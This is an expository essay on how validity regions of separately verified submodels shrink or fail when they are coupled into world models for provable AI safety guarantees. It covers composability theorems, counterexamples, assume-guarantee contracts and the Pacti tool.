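# Validity regions of world models built from separately verified submodels

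## What a validity region is and what coupling does to it

A validity region is the set of conditions under which a model's error on a stated quantity stays within a stated tolerance. For example, a model of smooth, slow flow in a pipe predicts pressure well at low speeds but badly once the flow turns turbulent, so its validity region includes only low speeds. Engineers have used this notion for decades, mostly because they reuse models that other people built. It now also matters for AI safety, because some researchers hope to prove mathematically that an AI system will not cause certain harms. Any such proof is about a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the relevant part of the world behaves.

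A world model of a power grid or a hospital combines submodels of the physics, the devices and the people. Different teams build these submodels and check each one separately before they are coupled. The coupled model has its own validity region. It is an open question whether one can compute that region from the submodels' regions, or whether it shrinks where the submodels connect without any check detecting the loss.

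### The guarantee and its world model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes a scheme with three components. A safety specification defines mathematically which effects on the world are acceptable. A world model predicts the effects of the AI system's outputs. A verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification. This guarantee is ideally a formal proof, but it can be something weaker, such as an upper bound on the probability of a violation. For a system that designs drugs, the specification might cap how toxic a molecule may be, the world model would predict toxicity from structure, and the verifier would show that the system never outputs a molecule whose toxicity exceeds the cap.

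The guarantee holds only "with respect to the world model". If the model misjudges what a molecule does to a human liver, the proof can be correct even though the drug is poisonous. Dalrymple and colleagues raise a version of this problem when they note that physics alone does not settle whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity depends on the state of human cells, which somebody has to infer from data.

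They meet the worry partly with arithmetic. Suppose the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A policy that provably satisfies its specification over n steps then does so in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. At one chance in a thousand per step, a thousand steps leave a guarantee of about 37 per cent. The formula takes ε as given for the whole model, and for an assembled model someone has to obtain it from the parts. Dalrymple and colleagues do envisage assembly. Approximate models could serve as modules of one another, in the way that science treats a fluid as molecules and molecules as atoms, and one system might pair rigorous models of its sensors with much weaker models of social behaviour. They accordingly want designers to represent the domain of applicability of the different pieces. The guarantee, however, needs the domain of the whole. (ARIA's *Safeguarded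 AI* programme, from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, funds mathematics for representing such models.)

### What "separately verified" usually means

Checking a submodel can mean verification or validation. Verification establishes that the model has a stated mathematical property, such as that its equations conserve energy or that its code computes what the equations prescribe. Validation establishes that the model matches the world well enough for some purpose. In *Validating Behavioral Models for Reuse*, Malak and Paredis use "verification" more narrowly, to mean showing that a computer program faithfully represents the conceptual model behind it. Following Karl Popper, they hold that an observation can refute a model for a given use but no finite amount of data can prove it valid, so a model that passes its tests is accepted only provisionally.

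A submodel labeled "verified" has usually passed a check of its mathematics or code, because a machine can complete that check. Passing may be weak evidence that the model's content is correct. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) examined 410 formal models that language models wrote to describe games and open-ended situations. Of the 135 game models, 134 passed a mechanical audit, but only 28 matched the reference model exactly, and the average structural overlap with the reference was 0.366, where 1 is full agreement. Exact matching is a harsh standard, since two differently written models can behave identically, and the reference model may itself be wrong about the world. The low average overlap is harder to explain this way. The faults included invented options in a game and missing stakeholders in a situation, and a planner that reasons correctly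 from such a model will still compute the wrong safety quantity.

*Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not establish that a world model is safe, because errors in observation, memory or dynamics can propagate into unsafe decisions. For a submodel, we need to know how accurate it is, about what, and where.

### Quantity, tolerance and conditions

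The idea of stating a model's validity region as part of the model goes back to the simulation theorist Bernard Zeigler in the early 1980s. His experimental frame specifies the conditions under which somebody observes a system or experiments on it. It has a generator that supplies inputs, an acceptor that checks whether the intended conditions hold, and a transducer that analyses the outputs. The frame describes only an experiment, so a statement about a model's validity must also specify how closely the model has to reproduce the result.

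Van Acker and colleagues formalised the validity frame in 2021, according to Biglari and Denil's *Real-Time Adaptive Abstraction and Approximation Using Validity Frames* (2023). Their frame holds the model's components, the properties it predicts, the "influencing factors" in its environment, the simulator or hardware it runs on, and the activities used to validate it. It therefore includes both the validity region and the procedure for finding it. Mittal, Eslampanah and colleagues complain in *Towards an Ontological Framework for Validity Frames* that the literature has no precise and general definition of the term.

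For example, Van Mierlo, Oakes and colleagues, in *Exploring Validity Frames in Practice*, compared measurements on a real resistor with a simple model based on Ohm's law, in which current rises in proportion to voltage. The quantity of interest is the current, the tolerance is 0.001 ampere, and the conditions are an ambient temperature of 50 °C and a voltage between 0 and 48.1 volts. (One sentence of the paper gives the tolerance as 0.1 ampere, which would be about half the current at 48.1 volts.) Above that voltage, the resistor's own heat changes its behaviour and the straight line no longer fits. Changing any of these ingredients changes the region. A looser tolerance admits higher voltages, and a different ambient temperature moves the voltage limit.

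Malak and Paredis (2004), in *Foundations of Validating Reusable Behavioral Models in Engineering Design Problems*, had earlier proposed a leaner object, the validity description, which is an upper bound on a model's inaccuracy over a fixed set of conditions. Their example is Newton's F = ma, which treats mass as constant. The fuller law adds the rate of change of mass times velocity. Multiplying a bound on that rate by a bound on the speed gives the largest error the simplification can cause. Neither quantity appears in F = ma. A user who reads only the equation cannot tell that its validity depends on them, so the builder has to write them down.

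The declared region is the one the builder writes down, and it can be wrong. Malak and Paredis's journal article uses the example of a steel beam under tension. The model predicts the beam's extension from force, length, stiffness and cross-section, and does not account for heat. Its validity description gives a maximum error of 0.24 mm for beams of 0.5 to 1 metre at temperatures between 290 and 350 kelvin. But a steel bar about a metre long grows by roughly 0.7 mm when it warms from 290 to 350 kelvin, and the model leaves out all of this growth. The true region for a tolerance of 0.24 mm is therefore smaller than the declared one. The hypothetical customers in the example need an error of at most 0.5 mm, and they accept the model because their own ranges all fall inside the declared ones. The model happens to be accurate enough for them, because their beam is shorter and their temperature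 swing smaller, and the article's own error formula gives an error of at most about 0.32 mm. But the procedure lets users decide without looking inside the model, so they would never learn that the error could exceed 0.24 mm. A second team that used the 0.24 mm in its own error budget would repeat the mistake.

Many models have no declared validity region at all. *Decision Oriented Technique (DOTechnique)* (2025) notes that the limits of a model's validity are sometimes poorly documented or not fully understood.

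### Three ways of joining submodels

A composite model can switch between submodels as conditions change. In Biglari and Denil's lane-changing simulator, two models that need little computation predict where nearby cars will be by assuming that nobody leaves their lane. When another car's indicator blinks, that assumption no longer holds, and the system switches to a model that simulates each driver's choices and needs far more computation. Switching this way combines the submodels' validity regions, so the composite can be valid over a wider range than any of its parts, but there is a risk of error at the borders between regions.

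*Validity Frames for Self-Adaptive Systems*, by Biglari, Denil and Gomes, contains an accidental example. It combines three controllers for a car's suspension, each with a guaranteed level of ride comfort for a band of speeds. The table of guarantees puts the borders between bands at 25 and 40 metres per second, but the formula that combines the controllers puts them at 30 and 50. Taken literally, the composite relies on the soft-spring controller between 25 and 30 and on the medium one between 40 and 50, outside their guaranteed bands, for a total of 15 of the 70 metres per second in its range. This is presumably a slip, and harmless in a position paper, but a program that compared the intervals would have found it at once.

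Submodels can also run side by side with a shared boundary. When an engineer connects the models of a resistor, a capacitor and an inductor in a circuit simulator, the software adds Kirchhoff's laws, which require the voltages at each junction to agree and the currents to balance. It then solves all the equations together. Each component helps determine the conditions in which the others operate, so none is upstream of the others.

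In the remaining arrangement, the outputs of one submodel become the inputs of another. For example, a model of a position sensor produces a distance, and a model of a controller uses that distance to produce a steering command. The quantity passed between them, here the distance, is called an interface variable.

For submodels that share a boundary or feed one another, all of them must be valid at the same time. Malak and Paredis express this as an intersection. A prediction holds only under conditions that lie in the region of the model and in the region of every input:

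C_P = C_M ∩ C_1 ∩ C_2 ∩ … ∩ C_N

Here C_P stands for the conditions of the prediction, C_M for those of the model, and the remaining terms for those of the N inputs. Because one model's prediction can be the next model's input, applying the rule link by link gives a derived region for a whole chain. That region can never be larger than the smallest region in the chain, so some shrinkage is ordinary, and anyone who does the calculation can see it.

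The rule gives conditions but no error bound for the final quantity. Malak and Paredis noted in 2004 that existing simulation tools could not carry validity descriptions through a calculation, and Biglari and colleagues still list the full composition of validity frames as future work. A simulation may also start inside a submodel's validity region and leave it during the run. For anything more complicated than an algebraic formula, the user may have to run the coupled model to find out whether this happens, and would then be judging the model's validity from quantities that the same model computed.

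### How the region shrinks, and what a check could report

The value of an interface variable can fall outside the validity region of the submodel that receives it. The submodel still returns a number, with no indication that the number is unreliable.

Errors can grow through the coupling even while every submodel stays inside its validity region. If one submodel turns a one-millimetre input error into a five-millimetre output error, the combined result can be inaccurate even when the neighbouring submodel is within its own tolerance.

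The parts of a system can interact in ways that no submodel represents. For example, heat from a motor can reach a sensor that another team modelled at room temperature. Each submodel passes its own tests, but the assembled model has no equation for the effect.

A check can report that an interface variable is out of range if the validity region includes a range for that variable and someone makes the comparison. Van Mierlo and colleagues describe a case where nobody made it at first. They set out to design a high-pass filter, a circuit that lets fast signals through and dampens slow ones, for sources of up to 100 volts and frequencies up to one megahertz. An automated search combined a resistor, a capacitor and an inductor from a library of simple models, and the simulation predicted a nearly perfect filter. The circuit behaved quite differently when built on a breadboard. The current through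 the resistor exceeded the limit of the Ohm's-law model, and the required frequencies were also outside that model's range. With the ranges added as constraints, the search produced a design whose measured behaviour agreed with its simulation. This result suggests, but does not prove, that the range violations caused the original mismatch, because the new design changed the circuit and the resistor models together and the analysis did not cover the capacitor or the inductor. It does show that the declared region held enough information to reject the first design before anyone built it.

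A range check can pass an estimate even when the true value is out of range. *Towards Illusions Awareness in Cyber-Physical System's Design* (Di Placido, Ferry and Deantoni, 2026) describes a small drone that follows the walls of an apartment and is meant to stay 200 mm away from them. During operation the localisation system reported 210 mm when the true distance was 190 mm, and the drone kept flying into the wall although nobody found a fault in the implementation. A monitor on the interface variable would have passed the reading because 210 is above 200. The coupling passed the 20 mm error on without amplifying it, and this was enough to cause the collisions because the controller treated the estimate as the true distance. The paper recommends adding an uncertainty interval to the controller's model and keeping a larger estimated distance from the wall as the error increases. In general,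 a check can detect error growth only if each submodel comes with a bound on its error and a measure of how strongly it responds to errors in its inputs, neither of which is in a list of permitted ranges.

Checks that work from the declared regions cannot detect a missing interaction, because those regions contain no variable for it. Di Placido and colleagues give an example with the same drone. On longer missions, the manoeuvres that avoid obstacles could drain the battery faster than the energy model assumed, even though the avoidance logic and the energy model might each be sound in isolation. Braun, Steimle and colleagues (2024), in *A Concept for Semi-Automatic Configuration of Sufficiently Valid Simulation Setups*, likewise warn that coupling effects and the simulation software itself may affect the validity of the results. They write each simulation model's region as a contract, which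 pairs an assumption with a guarantee. Malak and Paredis describe the builder's difficulty as one of "unknown unknowns", because the builder must ask whether the error depends on variables that nobody has yet identified. A team can discover such an effect by comparing the assembled model with the running system, for example by using the drone's flight logs. Until someone does, all the users' checks pass and they rely on a region larger than the true one.

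## Proofs that valid parts need not make a valid whole

For decades the US armed services built their own simulations and then tried to connect them. By the late 1990s the Defense Department wanted to assemble new simulations from libraries of existing components, which simulation researchers call composability. Practitioners already doubted that testing the components would be enough. Balci's 1998 conference paper *Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* lists the principle that successful tests of every submodel do not imply a credible overall model. Between 2003 and 2005 Mikel Petty, Eric Weisel and Roland Mielke built a mathematical theory in which they could prove this.

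### The theory and its theorem

Weisel's dissertation, *Models, Composability, and Validity* (2004), separates two meanings of composability. Components are syntactically composable if their implementations fit together, and semantically composable if it makes sense to combine the models inside them. Mahmood's *A Verification Framework for Component Based Modeling and Simulation* (2013) gives an example of components that meet only the first condition. They connect successfully, but the result is meaningless because one sends a whole number that stands for a target's bearing in degrees and the other reads it as the target's distance in kilometres.

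The theory is about semantic composability. A model is a computable function, which means a finite procedure that turns each input into exactly one output. The inputs and outputs are lists of whole numbers. A simulation runs the function repeatedly and feeds its memory back in:

(mₙ, oₙ) = f(mₙ₋₁, iₙ₋₁)

Here m is the memory, i the input, o the output and n the step. Composing two models means using the output of the first as the input of the second, so the composite is h(x) = f(g(x)). A composite of computable functions is always computable, so any models whose inputs and outputs fit can be composed, but Mahmood notes that nothing guarantees the result is useful.

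The theory defines validity by comparing a model with a perfect model, whose outputs match the real system exactly. Nobody has such a model of a real system, so it serves only as a reference point. As Szabo (2010) explains in *Composable Simulation Models and Their Formal Validation*, both models receive the same inputs, and at each step one measures the distance between their states. The composite is valid if that distance stays within a tolerance at every step. In these terms, a validity region is the set of inputs and starting states for which this holds.

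In *Modeling and Validation Challenges for Complex Systems*, Petty restates the theorem that, for non-trivial models, one cannot assume that separately valid components are valid when composed. He cites a 2003 paper by Weisel, Mielke and himself for the proof. The theorem has to exclude trivial cases, such as when every component reproduces its part of the world exactly on all inputs, because the composite would then be exact too.

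Szabo objects that the theory leaves out time, because each function turns its input into an output instantly, and that it cannot properly represent connections that split and rejoin. These omissions limit what the theory can guarantee about realistic simulations, but they hardly weaken the negative result. Valid parts do not always make a valid composite in a chain of instantaneous functions. Such a chain is a special case of a richer simulation, so valid parts cannot guarantee a valid composite in all richer simulations either.

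### A counterexample with two stages

Suppose that a sensor returns the true position x, and that a second device multiplies the reading by 10. The model of the sensor returns x + 0.1, and the model of the second device is exact. With a tolerance of 0.1, both models are valid for every input. The real system returns 10x, but the composite model returns

10 × (x + 0.1) = 10x + 1

The composite is off by 1.0 whatever x is, which is ten times the tolerance. (The same example works in the theory's whole numbers if one measures everything in tenths.)

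Malak and Paredis's intersection rule would give this composite a validity region containing every x, because both submodels are valid everywhere. But if users still need an accuracy of 0.1, the true region is empty. A range check would not help either, since the second model is valid for any reading it receives. Petty warns that a composite may be only as good as its least accurate component, as when a detailed vehicle model is run on crude terrain, but this composite is ten times worse than that.

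A more accurate sensor model would solve the problem here, because an error of 0.01 in the first stage becomes 0.1 in the second. For some devices, only a perfect sensor model would be enough. Suppose the second device is an alarm that sounds when the reading is above 5. At a true position of 4.95, the sensor model gives 5.05, so the alarm sounds in the model but not in reality. A smaller sensor error narrows the range of positions where this happens but doesn't eliminate it.

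Errors can also cancel. Suppose the sensor's model returns x + 1, and the second device passes readings on unchanged while its model subtracts 1. Each model is off by 1.0, so neither is valid, yet the composite is exact. A successful test of the whole therefore does not validate the parts. If an engineer later replaces the second model with a correct one, the composite's error rises from zero to 1.0. Petty writes that when a test fails, it may be hard to tell which component caused the error, and the fault may lie in an interface instead.

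These cases make it harder to search a library for components. In *Theory and Practice for Simulation Interconnection*, Page recounts his 1999 proof with Opper that choosing components to meet a set of objectives is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast for every library. The problem is NP-complete even in its easiest version, where written descriptions of the components are enough to judge a combination. Petty, Weisel and Mielke added an "anti-emergent" version, in which two models each meet an objective but their combination does not.

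Page and Opper also pointed out that every composite is itself a model, so known hardness results about models apply to composites. One of these results is that no efficient general method can determine whether a given state will occur during a run. This includes states in which an interface variable is outside the receiving submodel's validity region. Predicting whether a run will stay valid can therefore take a lot of computation, even when every submodel has a correctly declared region.

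### Properties that accurate parts do not determine

The problem in the two-stage example began with a small error, but the whole can have a property that none of its parts has even when every part is perfectly accurate. Suppose two teams map the doors of a hospital. One finds a door between the ward and the corridor, and the other finds a door between the corridor and the drug store. Only the combined map contains a route from the ward to the drug store.

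Elie Adam, in his doctoral work at MIT, called this kind of mismatch a generative effect. Write A ∨ B for the combination of systems A and B, and Φ(A) for the property that somebody observes in A. A generative effect occurs when

Φ(A ∨ B) ≠ Φ(A) ∨ Φ(B)

In the hospital, Φ is "yes" if there is a route and "no" if there isn't. The left side is "yes", and the right side is "no or no", which is "no". This matters for safety because a certificate often has this form. Two teams could each correctly prove that their doors give patients no route to the drugs, but the hospital would still have such a route.

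The problem comes from discarding information. If each team reported every pair of rooms that its doors connect, anyone could work out the answer for the whole building. But it is not always obvious how much to report. Suppose one team maps the western wing and another maps the eastern wing, and each lists only the routes that cross its wing from west to east. Joining the two lists would miss a route that enters the eastern wing, turns back into the western one through another door, and then enters the eastern wing again. *Obstructions to Compositionality*, by Caterina Puca and co-authors, uses category theory, a branch of mathematics concerned with how things compose, to classify how combining descriptions of the parts can differ from describing the whole.

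### How much the theorem rules out

Petty's theorem rules out inferring the validity of the whole from the bare fact that each part is valid. It does not exclude rules that use more information, such as the size of each error and how the next component responds to it. In the two-stage example, anyone who knows that the sensor's error is at most 0.1 and that the second device multiplies by 10 can assert that the composite's error is at most 1.0. People sometimes overstate the theorem. In *Credibility "for EACH USE"*, a mailing-list discussion among modellers revising a white paper, Morse (2021) said Petty had proved that "you cannot make any assertions" about the validity of a composition of two valid models, which the two-stage example contradicts.

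Petty himself recommends such a rule. He advises modellers to estimate the error range of each component, propagate the ranges through the composite, and revise the model if the total is too large. He also wants them to validate the composite as a whole, as software engineers test units first and then the system. Morse thought validation reports for individual components would still help people find parts that might work together.

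William Waites (2021), replying in the same discussion, thought the general result very likely true but gave two special cases in which one can say more. The better-known one is operator splitting, a way of solving a differential equation whose right-hand side is a sum of two models:

dx/dt = A(x) + B(x)

A propagator takes the state of a system now and returns its state a short time h later. Let φ_A and φ_B be the propagators for A alone and B alone, and φ_M the propagator for both together. Then

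φ_M(x) = φ_A(φ_B(x)) + O(h)

The last term is an error that shrinks at least in proportion to the time step h. Waites says physicists use this method to calculate particle paths around a synchrotron, with one model near the magnets and another far from them.

For example, suppose a tank gains one litre of water per minute and drains at a rate, in litres per minute, equal to the number of litres it holds. It settles at one litre, where the two flows balance. A split calculation with a step of 0.1 minutes alternately adds 0.1 litres and lets the tank drain for 0.1 minutes. The volume after each drain settles at about 0.951 litres, or about 0.995 litres with a step of 0.01 minutes. Both halves of the calculation are exact, so the whole error comes from taking them in turn. A step one-tenth as long makes the error about one-tenth as large, so the modeller can choose how much error to accept.

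This guarantee about composition limits only the numerical error, the distance between the split calculation and the solution of the equation with A + B. It cannot show that A and B describe the tank correctly, or that nothing is missing from the sum. If the real tank has a leak that neither model includes, shrinking the time step will not reveal it.

Waites's other case is Petri nets, diagrams in which events consume and produce tokens. Scientists use them to model chemical reactions, among other things. Modellers can join Petri nets freely and the result always has well-defined behaviour, but Waites says that whether it is the behaviour they want is a slightly different question. Davis (2006) makes a similar distinction in *Composability*, an appendix to a US National Research Council report, when he warns that the assumptions of combined models may be consistent but wrong.

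Both cases require strong conditions on the form of the models. For a mixed collection, Waites was willing to believe that one can say little more than that the interfaces match. A world model of a hospital is such a collection. Even agreement at the interfaces can be hard to establish. Davis points out that "the temperature" may mean the sea's surface temperature or an average along a path through the water, and a model that needs one can easily receive the other.

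Davis's committee advised the Defense Department to move away from the ideal of plug-and-play models towards a more modest goal. One of his reasons was that when a funder demands general composability, developers have an incentive to keep quiet about the limits of what they deliver, and managers may then see no need to pay for better methods.

### Whether a proof should follow the parts

A sound rule for combining proofs may not be the easiest way to prove something about the whole. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport argued this in *Composition: A Way to Make Proofs Harder*, a paper for a 1997 symposium. His example is mutual exclusion, the property that two processes never use a shared resource at the same time. He thinks it silly to prove facts about each process in isolation and hope that they add up to mutual exclusion. He would instead look for an invariant, a statement about the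 entire system that holds at the start and that every step of every process preserves. Any mathematical proof breaks a large problem into smaller ones. Dividing it along the boundaries between processes is one very constrained way to do this, and Lamport holds that it usually creates extra work.

For example, two tanks hold 80 litres of water between them, and each has room for 100. A pump moves water back and forth. Each stroke takes from one tank exactly what it adds to the other, so the total stays at 80 litres and neither tank can overflow. The proof is short, but it relies on the total, which is not a property of either tank. An engineer who has to certify the first tank alone must assume some limit on how much water the second will send, and that amount depends on how much the first has already sent to the second.

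The main argument for modular checking is that it reduces the number of states to examine. For ten components with 1,000 states each, a program has to examine 10,000 states if it checks them one at a time, but up to 10³⁰ joint states if it checks them together. Szabo identifies this exponential growth as a central problem in validating composed models. Lamport accepts that the extra work of a modular proof is justified if a computer can do it. He mentions processes simple enough for model checking, in which a program automatically explores the possible states of a system.

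Checking world models in modules also has practical advantages. Lamport's method needs somebody who can write every submodel in one mathematical language and find an invariant for all of them. When separate teams or companies build the submodels, and some keep the details secret, nobody may be able to do that. Modular proofs also make replacement easier. If the pump's manufacturer supplies a new model that meets the old one's guarantees, the proofs about the tanks still hold. With an invariant, the engineer need only recheck the pump's own steps, provided that the invariant still holds. But if the new pump can also draw water from the mains, the total no longer stays at 80 litres, and the engineer must find a new invariant and check every component against it.

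Lamport's objection is about effort, since either method, applied correctly, proves true statements about the same model. In a modular proof, most of the effort goes into the assumptions. For the tanks, someone has to find a limit on the incoming water that is low enough to prevent an overflow and that the neighbouring tank and the pump provably never exceed.

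## Computing the composite's region from assumptions and guarantees

The engineer certifying one of the two tanks needed a limit on the incoming water. A program can derive such limits if every component has an assume-guarantee contract, which is how Braun and colleagues express a model's validity region. The contract guarantees a property of the component, such as a certain accuracy, if the component's surroundings meet stated requirements, such as inputs inside the region.

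### The composition rule

Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007) proposed a general mathematical model of contracts for system design, and *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Damm and colleagues, 2018) treats the theory at book length. In this theory, assumptions and guarantees are sets of behaviours. A behaviour assigns a value to every variable, such as 5 °C outdoors, 20 °C indoors and 4.5 kW of heating. A₁ is the set of behaviours that satisfy the first component's assumption, and G₁ is the set that satisfy its guarantee. A₂ and G₂ are the corresponding sets for the second component.

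The guarantee of the composite is

G = G₁ ∩ G₂

because both components keep their promises at the same time. The assumption of the composite is the weakest A, meaning the largest set, for which

A ∩ G₂ ⊆ A₁ and A ∩ G₁ ⊆ A₂

The condition on the left requires the first component's assumption to hold whenever the surroundings satisfy A and the second component meets its guarantee. This is the interface obligation for that coupling, and the condition on the right is the same obligation in the other direction. A smaller set would also be safe, but it would exclude conditions under which the composite works.

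If both contracts are saturated, a formula gives A directly:

A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ not(G₁ ∩ G₂)

A saturated contract has a guarantee G that includes every behaviour in which the assumption A fails. The contract requires nothing of the component in those cases, so adding them to the guarantee does not change which components satisfy the contract. Replacing G with G ∪ not(A) saturates any contract.

In the formula, A₁ ∩ A₂ contains the behaviours in which both components' assumptions hold, and it corresponds to the intersection rule of Malak and Paredis. The set not(G₁ ∩ G₂) contains the behaviours that violate at least one component's guarantee. These never happen while the components work, so the composite does not need its surroundings to prevent them. This term allows one component's guarantee to satisfy another's assumption. Suppose a pump needs water below 60 °C and the boiler that feeds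 it guarantees water below 55 °C. Water at 70 °C would violate the boiler's guarantee, so the composite's assumption does not have to exclude it.

The set A still refers to internal variables, such as the temperature of the water between the boiler and the pump, but users of the composite can check only external conditions. The composite's region should therefore include an external condition only if every internal value that the guarantees allow under it also satisfies the assumptions. One such value is not enough, because a component may produce any value its guarantee permits.

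### A heated house

Suppose an engineer combines three submodels of a heated house:

| Submodel | Declared region | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| House | −20 to 35 °C outdoors | loses 0.3 kW for each degree between indoors and outdoors |
| Heat pump | −10 to 15 °C outdoors | supplies at most 6 + 0.1T kW at outdoor temperature T |
| Occupants | 18 to 26 °C indoors | predicts when people open windows or use other appliances |

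A thermostat set to 20 °C turns the pump down when full power would make the house warmer than that.

Intersecting the two outdoor ranges gives −10 to 15 °C. But at −10 °C the pump supplies at most 5 kW, which keeps the house only 16.7 degrees warmer than the air outside. The indoor temperature is then about 6.7 °C, far outside the occupant model's region. The intersection does not exclude this case because the occupant model has no outdoor range.

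The full rule includes the obligation that the house and the pump together keep the indoor temperature at 18 °C or more. The pump must be able to supply the heat that the house loses at 18 °C:

0.3(18 − T) ≤ 6 + 0.1T

5.4 − 0.3T ≤ 6 + 0.1T

T ≥ −1.5

The derived region is therefore −1.5 to 15 °C. The coupling removes 8.5 of the 25 degrees, all at the cold end, where a user would most want to know whether the heating is sufficient.

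The upper limit depends on the thermostat's guarantee. If the pump always ran at full power, the house would settle at 20 + 4T/3 °C, where T is the outdoor temperature in °C, and this exceeds 26 °C when T is above 4.5. The derived region would then be only −1.5 to 4.5 °C, although no declared region had changed.

### An influence that no submodel contains

On a cold evening every house in the street runs its heat pump at full power. The combined load lowers the supply voltage, and suppose that this reduces each pump's maximum output by 10 per cent. The condition for keeping the house at 18 °C becomes

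0.3(18 − T) ≤ 0.9(6 + 0.1T)

which holds only for T ≥ 0. The true region is now 0 to 15 °C, but the composition rule still gives −1.5 to 15 °C because no contract mentions voltage. At −1.5 °C outdoors the house cools to about 16 °C while every check passes. This is silent shrinkage.

The derivation is valid, but the pump's guarantee of 6 + 0.1T kW is false on such an evening because the output depends on a variable the maker left out. As with the drone's battery, checking the declared regions cannot reveal the omission.

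Adding an assumption to the pump's contract would make the problem visible. If the pump's maker had promised 6 + 0.1T kW only at a supply voltage of at least 95 per cent of normal, the composite would inherit that assumption, since nothing in the house guarantees the voltage. Users would see that someone outside the house has to guarantee it, but they would still need a model of the street to find out how often the voltage falls below that level and how much heat they lose.

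### Circular assumptions

Adding a model of the street's electricity supply creates a feedback loop. Suppose the network operator guarantees normal voltage as long as each house draws at most 3 kW, and the pump's maker guarantees a draw of at most 3 kW as long as the voltage is normal. Each guarantee matches the other's assumption, but the two contracts together still permit low voltage with a draw above 3 kW. In that state both assumptions fail, so neither guarantee is violated.

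The composition rule handles this case correctly when the contracts are saturated. The bad state satisfies both saturated guarantees but neither assumption, so A excludes it. Voltage and draw are both internal variables, so no condition outside the loop can prevent the bad state, and the derived region is empty. Using the original, unsaturated guarantees in the two conditions for the weakest A commits the circular fallacy of treating conditional guarantees as unconditional. Every state then passes, and the derived region contains everything.

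Circular reasoning can be sound if each guarantee depends only on past steps. Suppose that under each contract, if the assumption has held at every step up to n, the guarantee holds at step n + 1, and that both guarantees hold at step 0. Normal voltage and a low draw at step 0 then imply the same at step 1, and so on by induction. The argument needs both the one-step delay and the guarantees at step 0. After a long power cut, for example, the draw may be high at step 0 because all the houses are cold and all the pumps may restart together.

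This kind of induction proves safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. It does not work for guarantees that something will eventually happen. For example, if two programs are each guaranteed to send a message eventually, provided that the other does, both guarantees hold even if neither program ever sends one.

Not every loop is circular in this sense. The thermostat reads an indoor temperature that the pump itself affects, but the declared regions of the house and the pump restrict only the outdoor temperature, so neither assumption depends on the other's promise. (Errors that circulate in a loop need a further condition on its gain, even where the assumptions are not circular.)

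### Early automation

Programs have assembled models from parts with stated assumptions for more than three decades. In *Compositional modeling*, Falkenhainer and Forbus (1991) built a library of "model fragments" about thermodynamics and applied it to a ship's steam propulsion plant. Each fragment lists the objects it applies to, its simplifying assumptions, the operating conditions under which it holds, and the relations it contributes. The program looked for the simplest consistent set of fragments that could answer a given question. The full model of the plant used 83 fragments, but a question about what affects its efficiency needed only seven.

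The program also checked the operating conditions after a simulation. One problem had two oil drums joined by pipes to a central reservoir. The program first modeled both pipes with smooth flow, the simplest choice. The library allowed this only for Reynolds numbers below 2,300. (The Reynolds number indicates whether a flow is likely to become turbulent.) In the simulation, the number reached 54,000 in one pipe. The program detected the violation and rebuilt the model with turbulent flow in that pipe. It kept smooth flow in the other, where the number never exceeded 1,100.

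A check like this covers one run from one starting state, whereas the composition rule covers every condition in the region. The program also checked the smooth-flow model using a Reynolds number that the same model had computed, but the violation here was so large that the number's source hardly mattered.

Falkenhainer and Forbus's program calculates how a quantity changes by adding up all the influences in its fragments, under an explicit "closed-world assumption" that none are missing. To include enough objects for a question about the furnace and the superheater, the program finds the smallest system that contains both and adds the boiler, which is also in that system. But a person has to write down which objects belong to which system. For the heated house, the smallest system that contains the pump and the occupants is the house, so this procedure would leave out the street's electricity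 supply even if the library had a model of it.

They also assumed that every approximation has known limits, but admitted that in many cases these limits are unknown. The known limits are often rules of thumb that aim for errors of about 5 per cent. In a shorter paper, *Compositional Modeling of Physical Systems*, they conceded that the algorithm cannot guarantee sufficient accuracy in advance.

### Eliminating internal variables

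Pacti is an open-source tool that computes composite contracts. *Pacti* (Incer, Badithela and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the method with two buffers in series. The first takes an input i, assumes i ≤ 2 and guarantees an output o ≤ i. The second takes o as its input, assumes o ≤ 1 and guarantees an output o′ ≤ o. Because o is internal, the tool must remove it from the composite contract. The first buffer may produce any o up to i, so the only way to ensure o ≤ 1 is to require i ≤ 1. The composite therefore assumes i ≤ 1 and guarantees o′ ≤ i. A user who checked only the first buffer's assumption would have relied on i ≤ 2.

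The method uses the guarantees of an upstream component to simplify the assumptions of a downstream one. Pacti does not compose two components that drive each other's inputs when the assumptions of both depend on those inputs. This avoids circular reasoning, but the user has to break the voltage loop with a delay or model it as one component.

Pacti can also derive a contract for a missing part from a target for the whole system, an operation called the quotient. If the heated house had to stay at 18 °C when it is −5 °C outdoors, the quotient would require a pump that supplies 6.9 kW at that outdoor temperature. The existing one supplies 5.5 kW. Incer and colleagues apply the operation to a self-driving car at a crossing. Pacti derives the rate at which the vision system must recognise pedestrians from a target for the probability of behaving safely and a contract for the controller. The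 required rate is about 96 per cent at distance 1 and about 71 per cent at distance 5. These figures depend on a straight-line bound that relates recognition to safety, which the researchers calculated only for the range of recognition rates they sampled, so the derived requirement also has a validity region.

The early versions of Pacti accept only linear inequalities, as *Early Design Exploration of Aerospace Systems Using Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2024) notes. Users must approximate anything curved, such as the heat a surface radiates, with straight lines. The contracts also do not describe the order of events. *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts* (Narter, Zhao and Incer, 2026) extends the tool to contracts that describe how a system starts, what always holds and what must keep happening.

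The main example is an emergency-braking system. A supervisor commands a speed, and the vehicle follows it to within 0.5 metres per second. An urgent alert is active when an obstacle is at most 10 metres away, and a warning is active between 10 and 15 metres. When neither is active, the supervisor may command any speed from a tenth to a fifth of the distance, so at 17 metres it may command as little as 1.7 metres per second. But the vehicle's contract assumes that commands for normal driving are at least 2 metres per second. Pacti resolves the mismatch by adding an assumption, found in neither contract, that the obstacle is at least 20 metres away whenever neither the alert nor the warning is active.

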